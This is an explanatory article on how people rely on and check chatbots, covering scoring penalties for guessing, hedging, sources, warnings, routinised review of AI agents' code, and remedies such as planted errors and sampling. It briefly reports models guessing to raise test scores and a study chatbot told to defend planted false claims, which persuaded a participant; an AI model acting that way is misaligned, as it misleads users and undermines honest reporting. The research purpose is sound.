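To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen level of confidence t, the test sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

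**L = t / (1 − t).**

The penalty for a wrong answer must be 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 article.) At a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should decline, since answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. A model that is 80% sure should answer, as it would earn 0.2 points on average. The paid participants in the film-question experiments were scored under the 50% version of this rule.

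Penalising errors is an old idea, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that a test should state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. If the test doesn't state the penalty, the size of the penalty determines whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more freely.

The 2026 article tries this out on four models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tests a simple way of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results with no penalty stated. (The shares of wrong answers follow from the scores in the article.)

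| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with second answer as a check | Wrong, with second answer as a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who counted only right answers would conclude that it made every model worse. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the check raised all four models' scores.

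Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5's net score, its right answers minus its wrong ones, rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. Users can borrow this method by telling a chatbot to answer only if it is at least 90% sure, for example, but it will probably still be overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero when they answered only once, so they would have done better to decline every question. Newer models have since replaced all four.

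This research explains why a developer who wants high test scores has little reason to discourage guessing. It doesn't measure how many of the errors users see result from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues also accept that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model has to estimate how much an error would matter.

Developers' own rules leave this judgement open. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. It requires only that wrong answers be penalised, so it fits both a penalty of 0.01 points, under which a model should answer when it is just over 1% sure, and a penalty of 99 points, under which it should wait until it is 99% sure.

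OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. This is true, but declining also withholds some right answers. The second-answer check withheld ten right answers per 100 questions from users of Gemini 3 Pro, who would also have lost them by disbelieving the chatbot.

### How informative a hedge is

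A chatbot can hedge with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" rather than answer confidently or refuse. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trust an answer less when it opens with "I am not sure". This helps readers only if the chatbot hedges when it is likely to be wrong.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well unprompted hedges mark errors. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge is a good reason to check, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong. But the questions were evidently hard, and 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong too. A user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three quarters of the errors. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

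Models also rarely tell users when they have guessed at a detail missing from a question. If somebody asks when "the treaty" came into force without naming it, for example, the model has to guess which treaty they mean. Models answered 471 such questions without asking for the missing detail, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Stating the assumption would let users spot a misunderstanding at once, even if they know nothing about the subject.

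### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and many link to web pages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how both affect reliance. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. The follow-up prompts more often made participants surer of their answer than led them to doubt or change it. In 47 second attempts, confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight, and the answer changed in three.

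In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy overall |
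|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% |

In the top row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most of a pilot group got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers, although the rise for right answers is less certain on its own.

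The best format depends on how reliable the chatbot is. If people behaved the same way towards a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% of questions right with sources alone and 74% with both sources and explanations. The explanations would then mostly persuade people of true things.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people got 37.0% of questions right if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Clicking may not have caused the whole difference, since people who click may be more careful anyway. Some participants also treated links as a sign of quality, and 29 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had none. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but judging answers by whether they have links would work poorly if a chatbot attached irrelevant or invented ones.

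Some explanations contradicted their own answers. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so part of the difference may come from those three questions.

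### Free to check, and still misled

Outside the laboratory, people can search the web or ask another chatbot. Yazan and colleagues let 199 participants do this and used a browser extension to record which pages they visited. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answered half of them incorrectly. A button opened a Google search for the question.

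Access to other sources did not end over-reliance on the chatbot. Whether people checked its answers depended much more on the person than on the question, and hardly at all on whether the chatbot was right. Of the participants, 82 visited an ordinary website on all six questions, and 63 never visited one. People who said they trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, these differences cancelled out overall.

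In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong, and were slightly less accurate overall. This is better evidence of under-reliance than the behaviour they cite, which is that some participants consulted websites every time and preferred them to the chatbot. Checking every answer doesn't mean rejecting right ones, and it was reasonable when the chatbot was wrong half the time.

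Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy. The choice of questions probably contributed, because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For instance, they asked which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly describe it as the first. A person searching could easily find a page that repeated the chatbot's error and take it as confirmation.

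People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual, so the people who seek second opinions may simply be more accurate in general. Participants who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. A remedy should have this effect, but the study did not test whether teaching people these terms would help.

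The experiment also varied the chatbot's manner. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one that gave the same content but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It did not significantly reduce their accuracy on those questions, perhaps because many would otherwise have chosen a different wrong option.

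Warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether its answers are right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth sways people particularly when the chatbot is misleading, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers). Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of those counted it against the chatbot, so most people would probably not think to correct for warmth.

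### Warnings that lower all trust

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is meant to make users more cautious, and an organisation can easily attach one to every answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review the evidence on chatbots that people reasonably assume give information on an organisation's behalf, such as Air Canada's. They find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they consider. In one study, the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

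Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three steps that a warning has to affect: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on the result. A user may suspect an error but be too busy to check, or check and miss it. Most experiments measure only whether people follow the answer, so they cannot show which step went wrong when a warning fails.

An experiment by Bo and colleagues, included in the review, gave 400 people a chatbot's advice on questions from an American law school admission test and on numerical estimates. It compared a disclaimer with two stronger measures, highlighting uncertain passages and implying the answer without stating it, so that users had to work it out. These measures reduced over-reliance but did not generally improve appropriate reliance, which means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

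In the earlier example of 100 answers, the user followed 72 of 80 right answers and 15 of 20 wrong ones, and ended up with 75 right answers. Suppose a warning makes this user reject one in five of the answers they would have followed, without helping them pick out the bad ones. They now follow 12 wrong answers instead of 15, so over-reliance falls from 75% to 60%. But they also follow about 58 right answers instead of 72, so under-reliance rises from 10% to 28%. If they still correct three in five of the wrong answers they reject, their total falls from 75 to about 62. A study that counted only the wrong answers people followed would report that the warning had worked.

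A general warning does more harm when the chatbot is more reliable, because more of the answers it leads people to reject are correct. Users who trust chatbots by default may also ignore the warning, so it may mainly influence people who already check everything and don't need it.

Warning people about an AI system's particular weaknesses can avoid this trade-off. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people read descriptions of where a system tends to fail. These descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. The evidence is still thin, and none of the studies in the review compared error-prone topics with safer ones in the same experiment.

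An organisation can write such a description from its own log. If an airline finds that its chatbot is usually right about baggage but often wrong about refund deadlines, it can put a warning beside only the answers about deadlines. It could also stop the chatbot from answering questions about deadlines until the fault is fixed, which would protect customers who don't read warnings.

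## Routinisation: how checking stops

Routinisation means that checking becomes a formality. It can happen even when a worker knows exactly how often a chatbot is wrong. Suppose a bank's log shows that 2% of a chatbot's loan analyses contain a serious mistake, and the banker who approves them knows this figure. In the first week, the banker compares every analysis with the applicant's records. By the tenth week, they only glance at the summary before clicking "approve". Their checking has become routinised, but they are not miscalibrated, because their trust still matches the chatbot's reliability.

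Telling bankers the true error rate separates miscalibration from routinisation. A banker who believed that only 0.1% of the analyses were wrong now has a reason to check more, while one who already knew the rate has learned nothing new.

Routinisation also differs from deciding to stop checking. The employee in Huang and colleagues' model stops because checking is no longer worth the effort. In routinised work, checking may still be worthwhile, and the worker may even believe they are doing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it. One knew they were skipping checks and called it a "discipline problem". Another said that when very busy, they might not notice they were doing it.

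### When a routine is safe

Some routine is useful. Hannigan and colleagues accept that oversight can lapse when a chatbot handles standard problems that its developers trained it for, but they call for more oversight when tasks become varied or unusual. If the bank lends only to people with steady salaries, and the chatbot's error rate has stayed low for a year, a banker who reads every page may be wasting time that could go to a difficult application.

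A routine becomes dangerous when the cases change but the procedure does not. Suppose the bank starts lending to self-employed people, and the chatbot treats their best month's income as typical. Their applications arrive on the same form, and the banker gives them the same glance, although nobody has decided that a glance is enough for these applicants. An update to the chatbot can have the same effect even if the applicants stay the same. A routine is therefore safe only while somebody keeps testing whether it still suits the cases and the tool.

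### Why people stop looking

Most checks of a good chatbot find nothing. If 2% of analyses are wrong and a careful check catches 80% of the errors, a banker who checks 50 analyses has a 45% chance of finding no errors. At $30 a check, those 50 checks cost $1,500. They can still be worthwhile if errors are expensive, but the banker sees the time they take and not the money they save on average.

Users then turn their attention elsewhere. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent, an AI program that writes and changes code by itself, worked in the background.

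Long before chatbots, researchers noticed that people can come to monitor a machine less closely because it has worked well so far. They call this automation complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the experience they need when the machine fails.

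Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, even for people who are still checking. In visual search, where people look for a target in an image, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and studies it in people who sort images of white blood cells. When few cells are abnormal, people answer "no" more readily and miss a larger share of the abnormal ones. According to the summary of earlier research in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people who watch for a rare signal detect less as the signal becomes rarer and as the watch goes on.

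False alarms may help to explain why people stop checking. Suppose 80% of wrong loan analyses and 10% of right ones contain something that looks odd. If 200 of 1,000 analyses are wrong, 240 will look odd, and two thirds of those will be wrong. If only 10 are wrong, 107 will look odd, and 99 of those will be right. A banker who investigates the odd ones and almost always finds no error will learn to let them pass, including the eight that are wrong.

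The research on rare targets mostly concerns images and signals. Reading a legal brief or a market analysis takes more reasoning, and a reader can look up a doubtful claim, so the effect may differ in size.

### Fewer errors and weaker checks

Worse checking does not necessarily mean worse results. The number of errors that survive is

**errors left = number of answers × p × (1 − d),**

where p is again the chance that an answer is wrong and d the chance that a check catches the error. The table applies this to 1,000 answers, with invented figures.

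| Situation | Wrong answers | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor chatbot, careful checking | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Slightly better chatbot, weaker checking | 100 | 75% | 25 |
| Very good chatbot, half the errors missed | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Very good chatbot, no checking | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Very good chatbot meets unfamiliar cases, half the errors missed | 200 | 50% | 100 |

People catch a much smaller share of the very good chatbot's errors, yet only five remain, compared with 20 for the poor chatbot. Even if nobody checked the very good chatbot, fewer errors would remain than after careful checking of the poor one. A small improvement is riskier. When the error rate halves, more errors remain if the share that people miss more than doubles, as it does in the second row, where it rises from 10% to 25%. In the example based on Huang and colleagues, an even smaller improvement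 ended checking altogether and left the employer worse off.

Counting errors gives each one the same weight, however much harm it does. If each of the five errors that remain does more than four times as much harm as each of the 20 did, the total harm is greater than before. This could happen if better chatbots mainly stop making obvious mistakes, such as naming a company that does not exist, but keep making subtle ones, such as misreading a clause on who pays for a delay.

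The last row shows what happens if conditions change after a routine has lapsed. The banker who catches half the errors does little damage while there are only ten, but if the error rate returns to 20%, 100 errors get through.

A careless check can also be worse than either a careful check or none. With a 1% error rate and a $5,000 loss from each error, a careful check that catches 90% of errors saves $45 on average, and a careless one that catches 50% saves $25. If either check takes $30 of the banker's time, the careful one gains the bank $15 and the careless one loses it $5.

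### The recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

Hannigan and colleagues take the phrase "fall asleep at the wheel" from an experiment on hiring. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a mathematical model of a recruiter who gets an AI's signal about whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can follow the signal or make an effort, which always produces the right decision. If the recruiter dislikes the effort as much as a 10% chance of a wrong decision, they make it only when the signal leaves them less than 90% sure whether the candidate is good.

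In the model, a recruiter with a useless AI is never sure about a candidate, so they examine every one and make no mistakes. A recruiter with a perfect AI also makes no mistakes. An AI between these extremes sometimes leaves the recruiter 95% sure, so they follow it without examining the candidate and are wrong in one in 20 of those cases. Improving the AI can therefore make the decisions worse. Miscalibration does not cause these mistakes, because the recruiter knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

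To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so each one had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% accurate, and were told this figure in their instructions. They judged four applications without help and eight with the AI, and found out after each one whether they were right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

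| AI | Time per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 19 seconds | 74% |
| More than 99% accurate | 19 seconds | 85% |

(The rows with an AI add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without one.) Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, while those with the 85% AI spent about as long as people working alone. It would therefore be as accurate to say that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder as that the better one made them less attentive. The groups also hardly differed in how many sections of an application they opened.

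The extra effort shrank within the hour. In the first 16 of the main applications, recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 12 seconds longer than people working alone. In the last 16, they spent about eight seconds longer, but their accuracy did not fall.

The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the gap was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

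Recruiters given the 85% accurate AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had simply followed it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that they followed it too little. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI got only 85% right, so they must have overruled it in roughly one case in seven. They had read that it was almost always correct, which suggests that people don't always act on an accuracy figure they know. Dell'Acqua's model rules this problem out by assuming that effort always leads to the right decision, but recruiters working alone in the experiment were wrong 28% of the time.

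Collins also doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the gap in accuracy, though it might reproduce the difference in time. The instructions described the 85% AI as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as having performed "well" with "some mistakes", so it is unclear whether the stated accuracy or the wording mattered.

Retellings have made the result sound stronger. In a passage that Collins quotes from *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none, but in the experiment their average was two points higher. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an undated retrospective from the Harvard centre where Dell'Acqua worked, calls the results "clear and striking" and still cites the study as a 2022 working paper. The study used a prediction program rather than a chatbot,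 and the work lasted about an hour. It supports the idea that people adjust their effort to the quality of a tool, but it does not show that a habit forms over weeks or that employers should prefer a worse tool.

### Checks that could not have found the error

People can keep checking after their checks have stopped being useful. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, and in two it had a fault that the test did not detect. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

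Participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 tasks, although in 65 of them they did at least one check beyond the compulsory test. One task was to write code that added up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, the only extra checks were general ones, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.

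These checks seem to have reassured participants. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the hidden fault in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and their success with hidden faults then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed more of them at what could go wrong.

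A visible failure may briefly make people check more carefully. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a failed test, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the idea that a single success is enough to restore complacency, but the 11 cases come from only six people. The rate is also much lower than the 39% of hidden faults that participants fixed when the hidden fault came before the visible one. If vigilance had simply returned to its usual level, the rate should have been close to 39%, so chance or harder tasks probably contributed.

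*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 77 participants did with false statements from a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false details about the trip. They logged participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, but measured over-reliance mainly by how many of these errors remained in participants' work.

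Liu and colleagues used software to group similar stretches of activity and compared the groups with high and low over-reliance.

| Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Summarising the article | Scrolled quickly to a prominent place and pasted a long passage | Read the task first, then changed particular words and sentences |
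| Ranking the items | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items themselves |

Part of this pattern results from the measure itself, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. The study also does not show a routine developing, because each participant took part in only one session. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and may have hurried because of the time limit.

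In the ranking task, nine participants who had doubts paused, typed a follow-up question to the chatbot, and tended to accept its answer. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, and one participant reported that it "convinced me". A lawyer who asks a chatbot whether the cases it cited are real is making the same kind of check, which takes time and feels like diligence but relies on the source being checked.

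### What happens as users gain experience

Habits take longer to form than a laboratory session lasts, so records of real work are better evidence of them. The best so far come from programming. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, they propose a change by submitting a pull request, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten, and covered seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Reviewers also wrote less, with comments on particular lines of code falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

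In the same projects, approvals of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone. Easier work does not obviously explain the rise in approvals of AI agents' changes, because those changes did not become smaller.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the evidence better than justified trust, because reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would find fewer faults, write fewer comments and approve more changes. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later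 ones. This probably reflects a growing queue, though the records don't separate time spent waiting from time spent reading.

Fewer approvals by hand can also mean a different kind of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks permission before each action. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

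Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. An experienced user may reasonably let the agent open a file without review, but stop it when it starts to rewrite the wrong program. Such a user reviews less often but uses their attention better.

The figures are compatible with this reading but do not establish it. People who approve each action can refuse it when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they stop approving actions, interrupting is the main way left to object, so the rate could rise even if they noticed fewer problems. The increase is also modest, about four more interruptions per 100 turns, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Some interruptions have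 little to do with oversight. About 32% supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

To show that experienced users intervene better, researchers would need to count the harmful actions those users stopped and the ones they missed. Few users could supply these counts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, found that only 20% of them logged or audited what their agents did. It also hypothesises that developers review requests less closely as requests accumulate within a session, but does not test this.

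## Keeping people able and willing to check

People miss a chatbot's errors because they aren't paying attention or don't know enough to recognise them. A banker with 20 years of experience who misses a mistake while skimming a chatbot's loan analysis could find it by reading properly. A trainee who has only ever approved a chatbot's analyses may read every line and still miss it. A training course could therefore help the trainee, who won't benefit from reminders to concentrate, but not the experienced banker.

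### Doing some of the work by hand

Hannigan and colleagues recommend that users periodically do some of the work themselves to stay alert, "even though it is not strictly needed". For example, a banker might analyse two of every 50 applications without the chatbot.

Research on older automation gives this idea some support. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) put people in a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while monitoring an automatic engine system for failures. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, whether each person took over depended on how well they had been monitoring. Both arrangements improved monitoring. But a 90-minute experiment can't show how often a banker would need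 to work by hand over a year, and reading a loan analysis is quite unlike watching an engine display.

The main drawback of doing some analyses by hand is the extra time. If an analysis takes two hours by hand and half an hour to check, doing two of every 50 by hand raises the total from 25 hours to 28. Staff may also resent doing work that they know the chatbot could do, and rush it. They would get more from it if they compared their own analysis with the chatbot's afterwards, because that would also test the chatbot.

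### Planting known errors

Airport security officers look for bombs and guns that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this exposes officers to threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. At many airports, officers who catch too few of the added images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the added images.

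Laboratory experiments support the method. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planted targets reliably reduced the number of rare targets people missed, apparently because people came to expect more targets. Other remedies have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tested seven, including having people work in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms.

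Suppose 20 of a bank's 1,000 loan analyses are wrong, and the bank plants errors in 80 of the others, so that one in ten contains an error. The bank can tell its staff that it does this without revealing where the errors are. Deception might also help staff catch errors, since *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people detected more targets after researchers falsely told them they had missed some. But it would mislead staff about the chatbot's reliability, and the bank would lose their trust if they found out.

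Planted errors also let the bank estimate d, the chance that a check finds an error. This is otherwise hard to measure, because nobody knows how many real errors got through. If bankers catch 64 of the 80 planted errors, d is about 80%, give or take nine percentage points.

The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 planted images, and 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. An officer can learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. Similarly, a banker who keeps finding planted misspellings of names may get better at checking names but not at noticing that the chatbot has counted a one-off bonus as salary. The bank could avoid this by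 planting copies of real errors from its log.

Someone has to write the deliberate errors, and the software must reveal each one as soon as the banker has made a decision. Otherwise, the bank may lend money based on a false figure that it planted itself. False alarms take time to investigate. Some staff will feel that their employer is trying to trap them, especially if it uses the results to discipline people, although Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research suggesting that feedback can motivate people.

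Researchers have often planted errors in chatbots' answers to measure over-reliance, as in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, but not to keep people alert over months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in AI agents' work to measure how many get past both automatic monitors and human reviewers. The closest evidence that feedback helps comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers, who fixed more hidden faults after seeing how their first solutions had performed.

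### Answering before the chatbot does

A banker could also write down "approve" or "decline" after a quick look at each application, before seeing the chatbot's recommendation. Suppose the chatbot is wrong about 20 of 1,000 applications and the banker's quick decisions are wrong 15% of the time, independently of the chatbot. The banker will disagree with 17 of the chatbot's 20 wrong recommendations and with 147 of its 980 right ones. The banker can then examine 17 of the 20 errors by looking closely at only these 164 applications.

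In practice the benefit would be smaller, because an application that misleads the chatbot may well mislead the banker too. The chatbot is also right in nine out of ten disagreements, so the banker may learn to defer to it without checking.

Answering first, unlike manual work and planted errors, has been part of randomised trials with chatbots. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored three points lower, but this could be due to chance, with a plausible range from about two points higher to eight points lower. They also did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps, so the trial gives no sign that answering first improves decisions.

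*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* gives a more encouraging result. Clinicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases, and some could revise their answers after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. Those with the AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% without it, and the AI rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. But GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%, so clinicians probably kept some wrong answers they should have changed. No group saw the suggestions before answering, so the trial can't show whether the order mattered.

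Answering first takes a minute or two for a yes-or-no decision. For a market report, it would mean writing the report, which is the work the user wanted to avoid. An analyst could instead note the conclusion they expect and a rough figure for the size of the market, then look into any large difference.

### Checking a random sample

Instead of glancing at every answer, staff can check a few properly. If 2% of answers are wrong, each answer has a 98% chance of being right, and the chance that all 50 answers in a random sample are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The sample therefore contains at least one error with probability

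**1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.**

The table gives the chance for other sample sizes, and for a chatbot whose error rate has risen to 10%. The cost is based on $30 a check, as before.

| Answers in the sample | Chance of at least one error if 2% are wrong | Chance if 10% are wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 65% | $300 |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | $1,500 |
| 150 | 95% | Nearly 100% | $4,500 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 answers is weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable. Even if nearly 6% of its answers were wrong, a sample of that size would have a 5% chance of containing no errors.

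Samples are better at revealing that something has changed. Suppose a bank checks samples of 50 analyses by its chatbot and investigates whenever four or more in a sample are wrong. If the error rate is still 2%, about 2% of samples will trigger an investigation by chance. If it has risen to 10%, perhaps because the bank has started lending to self-employed people, about 75% of samples will trigger one.

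Sampling by itself removes few errors. If 1,000 analyses contain 20 errors, someone who checks 50 of them will on average see only one error. Sampling therefore suits work where each error does little harm, such as answering routine enquiries. For large loans, the bank still needs someone to check every analysis.

Staff will probably mind sampling less than the other methods because it gives them less to read. But it doesn't solve the attention problem, since errors are as rare in a random sample as in the rest of the work. The bank could add five planted errors to each sample of 50. This would give the checker more to find and help the bank tell whether a clean result is due to an accurate chatbot or a tired checker. The arithmetic applies to chatbots as well as to factory parts, but it doesn't show whether people check a sample more carefully than they would check everything.

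### What people learn when a chatbot does the work

All four methods assume that the person can recognise an error. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire this ability when a chatbot helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

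Programmers who used the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points instead of 17. The chatbot users were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although four people without the chatbot ran out of time on the second task.

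The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to check a chatbot's work. People without the chatbot ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

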